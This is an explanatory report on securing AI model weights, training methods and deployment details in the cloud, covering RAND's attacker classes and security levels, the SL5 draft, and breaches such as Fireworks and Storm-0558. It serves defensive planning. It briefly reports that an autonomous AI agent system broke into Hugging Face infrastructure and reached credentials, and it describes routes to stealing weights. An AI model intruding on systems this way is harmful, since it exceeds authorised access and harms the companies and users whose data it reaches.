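# Protecting AI model weights, training methods and deployment details in the cloud

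## The assets and the cloud systems that hold them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Training and serving them takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and most developers rent at least some of them. In cloud computing, a customer specifies workloads (defined sets of computing tasks) and a provider runs them on its own machines for a metered fee. According to *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a policy brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft's Azure runs models for OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, the largest general cloud providers. Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are called AI-focused cloud providers, or neoclouds.

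An AI developer that uses the cloud keeps its most valuable secrets on machines that another company built and maintains, and that several customers sometimes share. The protection those secrets need depends partly on who wants them. RAND, an American research organisation, distinguishes five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. The secrets also differ enough that a measure that protects one may not protect another.

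### Three kinds of asset

Model weights, such as those of Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. Today's large models have tens to hundreds of billions of weights, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how providers run language models. At two bytes each, a common format, 500 billion weights take up a terabyte.

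Algorithmic insights are the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. They can be very simple. One example is using separate machines for the two phases of a language model's response. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then produces the answer piece by piece, and the chip spends most of this phase waiting for data from memory. Researchers published this idea in 2024, and Noor and colleagues count it among the field's recent breakthroughs. If a company had found it first and kept it secret, any engineer there could have leaked it in one sentence.

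Deployment details cover how a developer serves a model and how customers use it: the architecture and configuration, the system prompts (standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation), the safeguards, the access keys and the customer traffic. The simplest example is an API key, a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the model service. The service bills the key's owner for every request made with it.

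The assets differ in number of copies as well as in size. Routine operations create many copies of the weights. Training software saves snapshots, every group of serving machines needs a full copy, and a developer that sells through several clouds puts copies in each. Insights are spread across code, experiment records, internal documents and people's memories, and nobody can count the copies. Keys are in customers' configuration files and, through carelessness, in public code repositories.

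The assets also differ in who needs access to them. Machines read the weights constantly, but hardly any person needs to copy the file, because researchers can usually work through software that runs the model for them. A developer can therefore tightly restrict access to the weights without stopping much work. Training methods are harder to restrict because research staff need them to do their jobs. Deployment details must be shared most widely, since operations staff, customers and outside vendors each need some of them.

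An owner can largely undo the loss of a key by revoking it, which ends the thief's access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes research by Google on criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it. One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The resale service in that case announced several outages, probably because victims were revoking their keys. Revoking a key only prevents future use, however, and doesn't help if the thief has already read customer records with it. Nobody can revoke a stolen copy of the weights, because it runs on the thief's own hardware without connecting to the owner's servers. A stolen insight is equally hard to recall, though it loses value as rivals discover or publish the same thing.

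### One model's path through the cloud

To train a model in the cloud, engineers put the training data in cloud storage and the training programs in a code repository, and scheduling software spreads the job across a large group of chips. Someone with access at this stage could read the training methods from the code, the choice and mixture of data, and the settings of each run, although there is no finished model to steal yet.

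Hardware faults are routine when training at this scale, so the software regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from which the job can resume. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful as the final model, and a developer that protects only the final file leaves the checkpoints in storage unprotected.

When training is done, the developer moves the final weights to the machines that will serve customers. Serving software copies them from storage, over the network, into the memory of the accelerators (the AI chips). Noor and colleagues note that this transfer alone can delay a newly started service by tens of seconds to minutes. The chips then read through the model's parameters again for each new piece of an answer, so the complete weights have to stay in working memory for as long as the model is answering requests. Encrypting the stored file protects the weights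 in storage, but protecting them in working memory requires hardware that shields that memory.

A gateway receives each customer request, checks the key, counts the usage and routes the request to a serving machine, where software adds the system prompt and applies the safeguards. During a conversation, the machine keeps intermediate results in memory to avoid computing them again. Noor and colleagues warn that when tenants (customers whose workloads share a provider's hardware) also share this memory, one tenant's prompts can leak to another.

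Model responses can reach the wrong people without an attack. In September 2025, Google found that a technical fault in the interface through which it offers AI models to cloud customers had sent a limited number of responses to the wrong recipients. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, the fault affected certain models from other companies but not Google's own Gemini models. Even perfect security for the affected models' weights would not have prevented this.

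*Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026), a later brief also by Brackett, lists the main layers of cloud services that a model passes through. The table shows the three kinds of asset alongside these layers.

| Layer | What happens there | Assets within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Decides which people and programs may use which resources | All three, up to the limit of whatever the account in question may do |
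| Computing and virtualization | Divides physical machines among workloads; schedules training and serving | Weights in memory, training code as it runs, customer traffic during processing |
| Storage | Holds training data, checkpoints, finished weights and model outputs | Weights, insights contained in data and code, saved customer records |
| Logging | Collects the records that staff need to detect faults and intrusions | Mostly deployment details; also insights, where training runs write their settings to the log |
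| Serving software | Loads the weights onto chips and adds or removes capacity | Weights, configuration, system prompts, safeguards |
| Customer gateway | Receives requests and returns answers | Keys, customer traffic, and the model's outputs |

In the same brief Brackett writes that AI assets in the cloud are "only as secure as the weakest component of their infrastructure". This is almost literally true of the identity layer, because an intruder with a powerful enough account can get through all the other layers, but it is too strong for the other components. A leaking log may expose customer conversations without giving a route to the weights, provided the developer has kept the two apart. Whether one weak component exposes everything depends largely on how the developer designs the system.

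### Who is responsible for which part

An AI developer that moves to the cloud hands part of its security work to the provider, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, power, networks and physical machines, as well as the software that divides those machines among customers. The developer still decides who may log in, what each account may do, where the keys are kept and what its own code does. The exact division depends on the service. A developer that rents bare machines has to secure nearly all of the software on them, while one that rents a managed platform leaves much of that to the provider.

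Trust in a cloud, as Brackett defines it, includes knowing that customers' configurations are secure against external threats and that the provider itself has no excessive access. A developer's own staff can work on securing its configurations, but the developer depends heavily on what the provider chooses to reveal about its own access. According to the Atlantic Council brief of 2026, cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws in their services that they can fix without any action by the customer. As a result, the developer often cannot tell how well the provider is doing its part to protect the system.

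The division is harder to manage when more than two parties are involved, as is often the case. Brackett reports that Google agreed to use CoreWeave's machines to deliver computing power to OpenAI, and that Oracle contracted the AI-focused provider Crusoe to build capacity for OpenAI. Each extra company has its own staff, credentials and incident procedures, and a developer may have a contract with only one of the companies.

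Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026, and the second began at another company. On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Later that month, criminals attacked a separate cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on October 24 they used that access to reach the machines and run their own workload (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks' customers may have had no dealings with that provider.

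The damage also spread to the customers' own systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's summary of the companies' statements, describes two cases. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in, and an attacker entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read driver's licence data. Uber's alerts never fired. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. Even a clear contract that made Uber responsible for the environment and Fireworks responsible for the credential would not have stopped any of this. Customers need someone to limit what a vendor's key can open and to notice when it is used strangely.

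### The claim that cloud security is AI security

Brackett concludes in *Cloudbusting* that, because of this dependence, securing the cloud can protect AI companies' intellectual property, including model weights, research methods and the proprietary details of how AI is used. Brackett also concludes that policies and security practices that hamper efforts to secure the cloud could put AI development and deployment at risk.

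Good cloud security is necessary for protecting these assets, because all of a model's weights and nearly all of its traffic pass through the cloud's layers. It provides most of the protection that weights need, but much less of what insights need. An employee who remembers a training method can take it home however secure the cloud is, and a customer can use a gateway that is working as intended to collect a model's outputs and train a rival model on them (distillation).

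The second half is more of a warning than a finding, and how far it applies depends on the rule. Brackett is mainly concerned with data localization laws, which keep data or computing inside a country, and some of these laws may do more harm than others. Developers could also weaken their own protection even where no law contributes to the problem. AI chips are scarce, and Brackett expects that scarcity could lead customers to overlook security requirements in order to get computing power quickly.

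### What a theft would cost

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, in a passage quoted by *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), argues that weights are the product of nearly everything a developer has paid for: the computing power, the collected and processed data, and the algorithmic work that went into training. In some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. RAND's claim is sensibly limited to some cases because running a very large model still takes expensive chips and competent engineers. The same file is therefore worth far more to a state or a rival company than to a lone criminal.

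Stolen insights do harm more slowly because the thief still has to train a model, but they can make that model and later ones cheaper or better. Stolen deployment details cost money directly through fraudulent charges and lost customers, and an attacker may also learn from them where the safeguards are.

Theft of the weights also puts the public at risk, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos explains that a company can put safeguards around a model that runs on its own systems, but that they become meaningless once someone else has the weights. Anthropic, for example, discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could detect this and ban the accounts because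 the model ran on a system it oversees. A thief running a stolen copy would have no account to ban, and techniques exist for removing the model's safety training.

Companies publish some powerful weights on purpose, and more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need capable models too. Theft can still endanger the public, partly because the best closed models are ahead of the open ones. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, says that K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The harm to the public from a theft depends on the size of that lead and on what the extra ability can be used for. A thief can also keep a stolen model from defenders, who would have access to it if it were published.

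### The public record of weight theft

The Fireworks breaches also bear on whether anyone has yet stolen model weights from the cloud.

In November 2026 Fireworks told customers that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Two Chinese-language reports, 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) and 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), say explicitly that the intruders reached unfinished model weights. The second adds that Fireworks had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its serving systems. Fireworks' wording leaves open whether anyone copied a usable model. The models were also its customers' unfinished ones rather than the finished weights of a frontier developer.

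Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for others, had another intrusion in 2026 that was less related to weights. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

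Neither incident is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's finished weights, but it is no longer safe to claim that no outsider has accessed any company's weights in the cloud. A lack of public reports doesn't prove that no theft has happened. A careful thief leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out, and the Atlantic Council brief points out that without a legal duty, companies can refuse to acknowledge incidents. A company's first statement can also be wrong. According to 林, Fireworks initially said in October that it had detected no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets, and the correction came a month later.

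## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Keeping a lone hacker away from a model costs far less than keeping out an intelligence service, so a developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop before it can judge whether its security is good enough. Most of the vocabulary for that decision comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which describes five classes of attacker, the ways they might steal weights, and a level of protection to match each class.

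### Five classes of attacker

RAND groups attackers into five classes called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. It defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation and by what the attacker already has at the start. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints these definitions and uses the same classes in a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting training methods and research knowledge.

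| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
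| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, legitimate access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
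| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

Each class describes an operation, so one organization can run operations in several classes. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks many companies at once to see which are careless, and as OC3 when it spends months on one of them. The top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a developer that says it is worried about "a state" hasn't specified which class it faces.

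OC3 includes both senior researchers who turn against the company and teams of ten outside professionals. Such a researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has the access that the outsiders would spend months trying to get. RAND puts both in one class because stopping either takes about the same investment, although the measures needed are only partly the same.

The budgets cover only the particular operation, not the tools and access that a state has already paid for and can reuse. RAND therefore warns against judging a system by what it would cost to break into from scratch. The estimates also mostly assume a foreign state working in secret. RAND expects a developer to find defense much harder if its own government's intelligence services are willing to act against domestic companies.

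### How experts judged 38 ways to steal weights

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, it listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Four are ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people.

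Nearly all of these attacks have happened. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, which started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch had been available for more than two years. Keeping all its own servers up to date would not have protected LastPass from this attack.

For each vector and each attacker class, experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely one operation was to succeed. They were to imagine an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, except that if a method was aimed at a particular defence, they assumed the company had it. An attack counted as successful if it moved the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief would need other methods to steal them. Each score refers to the member of the class who is best at that method.

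A score describes one operation, so it understates the danger to a company that many attackers want to steal from. For example, if a method had a 10 percent chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

RAND showed experts draft scores and asked them to focus on the ones they thought were wrong. It also held workshops where they could argue in person, and settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a simple average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Where someone claimed that a class of attacker could not use a method but documented cases showed that it had, RAND relied on the cases.

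The scores then helped to determine the security levels. A measure against a given method first appears at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only a company that expects attacks from a state, rather than just from criminals, needs to defend against those eight. RAND then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, mainly to account for how measures work together and to add backup defences, so the final levels depend a good deal on judgement as well as on the scores.

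### What each security level adds

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, are cumulative. SL1 should stop amateurs, and a developer can meet much of it by using a modern cloud provider, turning on multifactor authentication, updating software and giving each account only the access it needs. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard security products because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws.

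SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. It mostly requires applying ordinary security measures everywhere. The developer keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, tracks every copy of the weights, and has outsiders test its defences. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

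At SL3 the developer has to assume that the attacker already has some access or knows of an unreported flaw. The developer reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, has those people work through software that makes the weights hard to copy, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and watches for unusual behaviour by staff as well as outsiders. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

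SL4 is meant to defend against ordinary state operations. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software alone at the critical points and wants hardware to limit how fast data can leave the weight storage. It also calls for confidential computing (hardware protection for data during processing), four independent layers of security, a security team experienced with state attackers, and vetting of investors. These measures disrupt daily work much more than those at lower levels.

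SL5 adds complete isolation of the stored weights from outside networks, constant supervision of anyone who enters, protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence, and eight independent layers of security. RAND exempts weights in production use from the isolation because customers have to be able to reach them. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it.

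RAND qualifies its claims about what each security level can stop. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is designed for, one at SL4 can likely stop *most* standard state operations, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. Some standard state operations would therefore succeed even against a system that fully complies with SL4.

Strong protection in most areas also doesn't make up for a serious gap in one. A company that has implemented nine-tenths of the SL4 measures may be no safer than one at SL2 if the missing tenth leaves a spare copy of the weights unguarded.

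### From levels to lists of controls

In 2024 RAND described its lists as informational benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a basis for certification. Two later documents go further and build on Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a requirement specific enough to check, such as that a certain command needs two authorized people.

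RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) adapts 262 controls from the catalogue to protect weights against organized crime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. The 2024 scores put at most 30 of the 38 vectors within reach of OC3, so either the list or the scoring has changed a little. RAND designed the controls so that developers could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. That timeline is a goal, not a record of how long any company took, but it means a board can schedule SL3 and an auditor can examine it.

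The SL5 Task Force is working on the other end of the scale. This non-profit group, founded in March 2025 and housed at the Institute for Security and Technology, brings together government specialists, data center companies and security staff from AI developers. It aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. They want a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

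The online edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. Thiergart and colleagues list only what SL5 needs beyond existing government baselines, and this version covers only the part that takes years to prepare, so the number of controls doesn't mean that SL5 takes less work than SL3. They plan to add a full mapping to the baselines later.

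Most of the measures that take years involve facilities, hardware and workforce. The rooms would follow US government rules for handling sensitive intelligence, with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, radio shielding, no wireless devices and, as far as safety codes allow, no windows. Two people with the highest of five internal clearances would have to be present at all times. The AI chips would need security features that current chips partly lack, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a developer can't gain influence over a chip maker's plans after the fact.

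The network that Thiergart and colleagues propose would have no connection to the outside world. A company that sells access to a chatbot could hardly work that way, and the draft is mainly meant for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. They expect such a developer to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If they are wrong, far fewer companies will be willing to pay for this design.

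### An example: criminals now, a state in two years

Suppose a developer has finished SL2 and serves its model from a rented cloud. Organized criminals already want to steal the model, and the developer expects its next one or two models to interest a foreign state within two years.

The developer needs SL3 now and is already late. The level it will need in two years depends on how badly the state wants the model. SL4 is the right goal if the model would be one of perhaps a hundred targets that year. SL5 makes sense only if the model would be among the few things the state wants most. A system that can do most of a developer's research could well be one of them, but a good, replaceable commercial model probably wouldn't be.

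RAND usually recommends getting one security level working properly before spending on the next. But if a company has to move up several levels within a few years, RAND recommends identifying the slow parts of the higher levels and starting them in parallel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice about protecting insights, and name buildings, personnel programs and supply chain checks as the slow parts.

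The table applies this advice to the example. The middle column draws on RAND's description of SL3, and the last column draws on RAND's description of SL4 and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Area | Finish this year | Order or begin now |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Find all copies, delete spares, move the rest to dedicated and monitored machines | Design isolated storage in which hardware limits the outgoing data |
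| People | Reduce access, require joint approval, start an insider threat program | Set up deeper vetting; recruit staff with experience of state attackers |
| Chips | Check where hardware comes from | Reserve chips that support confidential computing; tell chip makers what SL5 would need |
| Buildings | Lock or guard data centers at all times and search them for unauthorized devices | Choose a site and plan shielded rooms, if SL5 is a real possibility |
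| Testing | Hire an elite outside team, give it the code, and have it play an insider | Find testers who know how intelligence agencies work |

Because the developer in the example rents its machines, its cloud provider would have to meet many of the requirements in the last column. The developer should write these requirements into its next cloud contract, because a contract signed this year without them could still be in force when the state becomes interested.

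The company also cannot treat SL4 as due in exactly two years. An OC5 operation takes years by definition, and RAND notes that most advanced attackers stay undiscovered for years. A state that expects to want the model in 2028 has good reason to break into the company's network now and wait. Regular searches for intruders, which are part of SL3, therefore also help defend against states.

The timing for SL5 is worse. The SL5 Task Force, which started in 2025, is aiming for a period that only begins two years from now. If the developer turns out to need SL5 before the building is ready, it will have to delay the model or run it with protection it knows is too weak.

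### What developers have promised and what they have reached

There is little public evidence about which security levels AI developers have promised or which they currently meet. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compares what two developers had committed to. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. By definition, SL2 would leave those models vulnerable to crime syndicates and insiders. According to Nevo, OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

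Both criticisms refer to the second version of the company's safety framework. Newer versions may differ, and a company can be more secure than it has promised to be. Nevo led the RAND study that created the levels, and was arguing for a large government program to reach SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft. According to the acknowledgments, contributors don't necessarily endorse the contents, so their involvement is not a promise by either company.

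The best available figure for frontier developers' current security levels is one person's estimate. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) put most of them at about the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on parts of SL4 and others much lower. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to these companies' security teams, so the estimate is better informed than most. But Thiergart explicitly called it personal, and it dates from May 2025, so a developer that moved quickly could have finished SL3 since then.

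There is more agreement about the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts current best practice below SL5 and expects that, without a change of course, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. Nevo found no existing facility that could both make full use of a frontier model and protect it from a top-priority state operation. Everyone making these assessments works on SL5 and has some interest in showing a large gap, but no developer has publicly claimed to have reached SL5.

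### How much weight the framework can bear

RAND based the levels on expert judgement and reports where the experts disagreed. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, a limit others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

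RAND replies that more data of the usual kind wouldn't settle the matter. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a study of known attacks would make states look weaker than they are. This is a fair point, but it also means that outsiders have little evidence for checking the upper levels. I think it's sensible to treat SL1 to SL3 as close to professional consensus, and SL4 and SL5 as reasoned precautions whose effect nobody outside government can measure.

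AI may also be making the attacker classes outdated. Thiergart pointed out in 2025 that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Since then, Hugging Face has reported a break-in by an autonomous agent system. Nevo expects AI to strengthen especially those attackers with few resources, and worries that defenders will adopt the same tools more slowly because they have to test and approve them first.

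RAND's definitions still work fairly well when AI tools make attackers more capable. They compare an operation with what a certain number of skilled people could do, so an operation by one amateur whose AI tools do the work of ten professionals counts as OC3. RAND's old feasibility scores are less reliable, because RAND meant them as estimates for the time of writing. A developer that used them to decide it only had to defend against OC2 should reconsider. If cheap tools move many attackers up a class, SL3 becomes the minimum for companies that once thought SL2 was enough.

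RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If that is true, a developer might ask why it should pay for SL4.

One answer is to run trained models in purpose-built SL5 facilities, as RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and applies mathematical proof to critical components. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. The design doesn't address how to train models at SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that training spread over several sites could continue under their own rules.

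The other answer, which Thiergart argues for, is that even if developers don't reach the top level in time, they can make theft take far more of an attacker's resources. I find this the more persuasive of the two for most companies. A state can attempt an OC4 operation against almost anyone, but it can run only a handful of OC5 operations across all its military, political and industrial targets. A developer at SL4 can still lose its weights to an OC5 operation, but the state would have to give up something else it badly wanted.

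## Finding where cloud weaknesses expose the assets

Once a developer knows which attackers it has to stop, it needs to list the routes they could take to each asset. A route is a chain of steps from a place where an outsider can start to the asset itself, and each step relies on a permission or a flaw. A list of flaws isn't enough, because a severe flaw may lead nowhere near the weights, and an attacker may be able to reach them directly through a forgotten account with modest rights.

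### Tracing a route back from the asset

It is easier to start at the asset and work outwards than to start with everything an attacker might try. The defender lists every copy of the asset and the programs and accounts that can read each copy, then asks who can act as one of those accounts or change one of those programs. The defender repeats the question until the answer includes someone outside the company.

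A map of the data center makes it harder to overlook a system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone trains and runs models. The data storage zone holds datasets and models, and often exchanges them with outside systems. The access zone connects the data center to outside networks and checks who is logging in. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, schedule jobs and manage identities. Defenders can easily forget the management zone because the weights don't normally pass through it, but whoever controls it can often send commands to the other three. The draft leaves out buildings, power, suppliers and staff, so defenders have to add those to the map.

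Suppose the asset is a late checkpoint of a model in training. The training job and a backup program can both read it. An engineer can start a training job, so anyone who takes over the engineer's laptop can too. The job also runs open-source packages downloaded from a public registry, so whoever controls one of those packages can run code inside the job. The provider's administrators control the machines these programs run on. These are three routes from outside, and two of them (the laptop and the package) depend on what the training job may read. If each job can read only its own run's checkpoints, an intruder on either route gets at most one model instead of the whole archive. Steps that several routes share, such as the job's read access here, are usually the best place to spend money first.

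A permission list shows what access people should have, so the defender also has to test what they can actually reach. A tester can log in with an ordinary engineer's rights and try to open the checkpoint, or plant a decoy file and see whether anyone notices when it is moved. In the Fireworks case, Uber had alerts, but they never fired.

Most routes use at least one of five classes of weakness.

| Weakness | What fails | Assets within reach | Sign or test |
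|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity or signing key | A system accepts an intruder as a legitimate user | Everything the account may open, or every account that trusts the key | Logins with no record of a matching sign-in; keys past their retirement date |
| Misconfigured storage | Access rules admit people the owner never meant to admit | Checkpoints, weights, training data, logs, saved passwords | Open every storage address from outside without logging in |
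| Failed isolation between tenants | One customer's code reaches the shared host machine | Other tenants' weights in memory, prompts and keys | Check the version of the isolation software on every host |
| Compromised shared software | A trusted package carries an attacker's code | Source code and keys on staff machines and build systems | Search all installed packages for known bad versions; watch for new outgoing connections |
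| Compromised provider | An intruder gets into systems that the customer can't see | Any copy or key the customer has left with the provider | Leave decoy keys with the provider and watch for their use |

The cases below show that these weaknesses are real, but none is a known theft of a frontier developer's weights. In two of them, security researchers found the weakness, and nobody has shown that an attacker used it. In the others, the intruders mostly reached email, code, credentials or test data.

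### Stolen identities and signing keys

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token that other services accept in place of a password, and signs it with a secret key. A thief who steals this signing key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords, whereas a thief who steals one customer's key, as many did in the autumn 2026 wave of AI key thefts, can use only that customer's account.

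In May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558, which investigators linked to China, broke into the Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. Victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually detailed because Microsoft cooperated fully with the board, a US government panel that has since been dissolved.

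The attack required two failures. The first was that an old key still worked. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced this type of key by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process, and they had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The second failure was that the key worked for business email as well as consumer email. It was meant only for consumer email, but Microsoft hadn't adequately updated the software that had to distinguish the two types of key. Together, these failures gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

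On June 15, 2023, the State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed. The next day, a custom alert nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" by the department's staff went off. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed as normal, but the staff investigated anyway. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, so a customer without that licence could not have built the same alert.

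The 2023 Microsoft intrusion suggests three tests. A provider can compare the tokens its services accept with those its identity system has issued. Microsoft's identity system had not issued the forged tokens, so a routine comparison might have caught them early. A provider or developer can also list its signing keys by age and try each one on services that should refuse it. The third test is to check how far back the logs go. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to May 15, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days.

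Even a long investigation may not reveal how a key was stolen. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but had proved none of them when the board finished its review nine months later. Microsoft suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered its corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. It has produced no specific evidence of that connection.

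Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to take email. A similar theft from an AI developer would first expose algorithmic insights, since researchers discuss their methods in messages and attachments. It would expose the weights only if the storage holding them accepted tokens signed with the stolen key. A defender should therefore find out which services accept tokens signed with each key, and ask the provider about any keys that only it can see.

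### Misconfigured storage

Nobody has to break anything to read misconfigured storage. The system works as its settings tell it to, and the settings are wrong.

In September 2023, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI research team had posted a link on the code-sharing site GitHub to open-source models and training data. The link gave access to the whole storage account instead of the intended folder, exposing 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft revoked the link within two days of Wiz's report and said the link had exposed no customer data.

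The link also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models that other people were downloading. A defender who checks only who can read an asset would miss this. For weights, write access to the storage matters nearly as much as read access, because a developer might later train or serve a model that someone has altered.

Wiz found the exposure by scanning the internet, and a developer can scan its own storage the same way. Someone outside the company network, without an account, tries every storage address and every link that staff have shared. A complete list of links is hard to compile because the type Microsoft's researchers used carries its own permissions and doesn't appear in a central register. It is safer to forbid such links for any storage account that holds weights or checkpoints, and to keep public files in a separate account that contains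 nothing else.

The search should also cover backups. The private files in the Microsoft case included backups of ordinary work computers. Nobody would have listed these as AI assets, but the passwords in them could have been the first step towards reaching one.

### Failed isolation between tenants

Cloud services often run customers' software in containers, which are isolated environments that share the host machine's operating system. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but a flaw that lets code out of its container (a container escape) may give an attacker control of the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape from.

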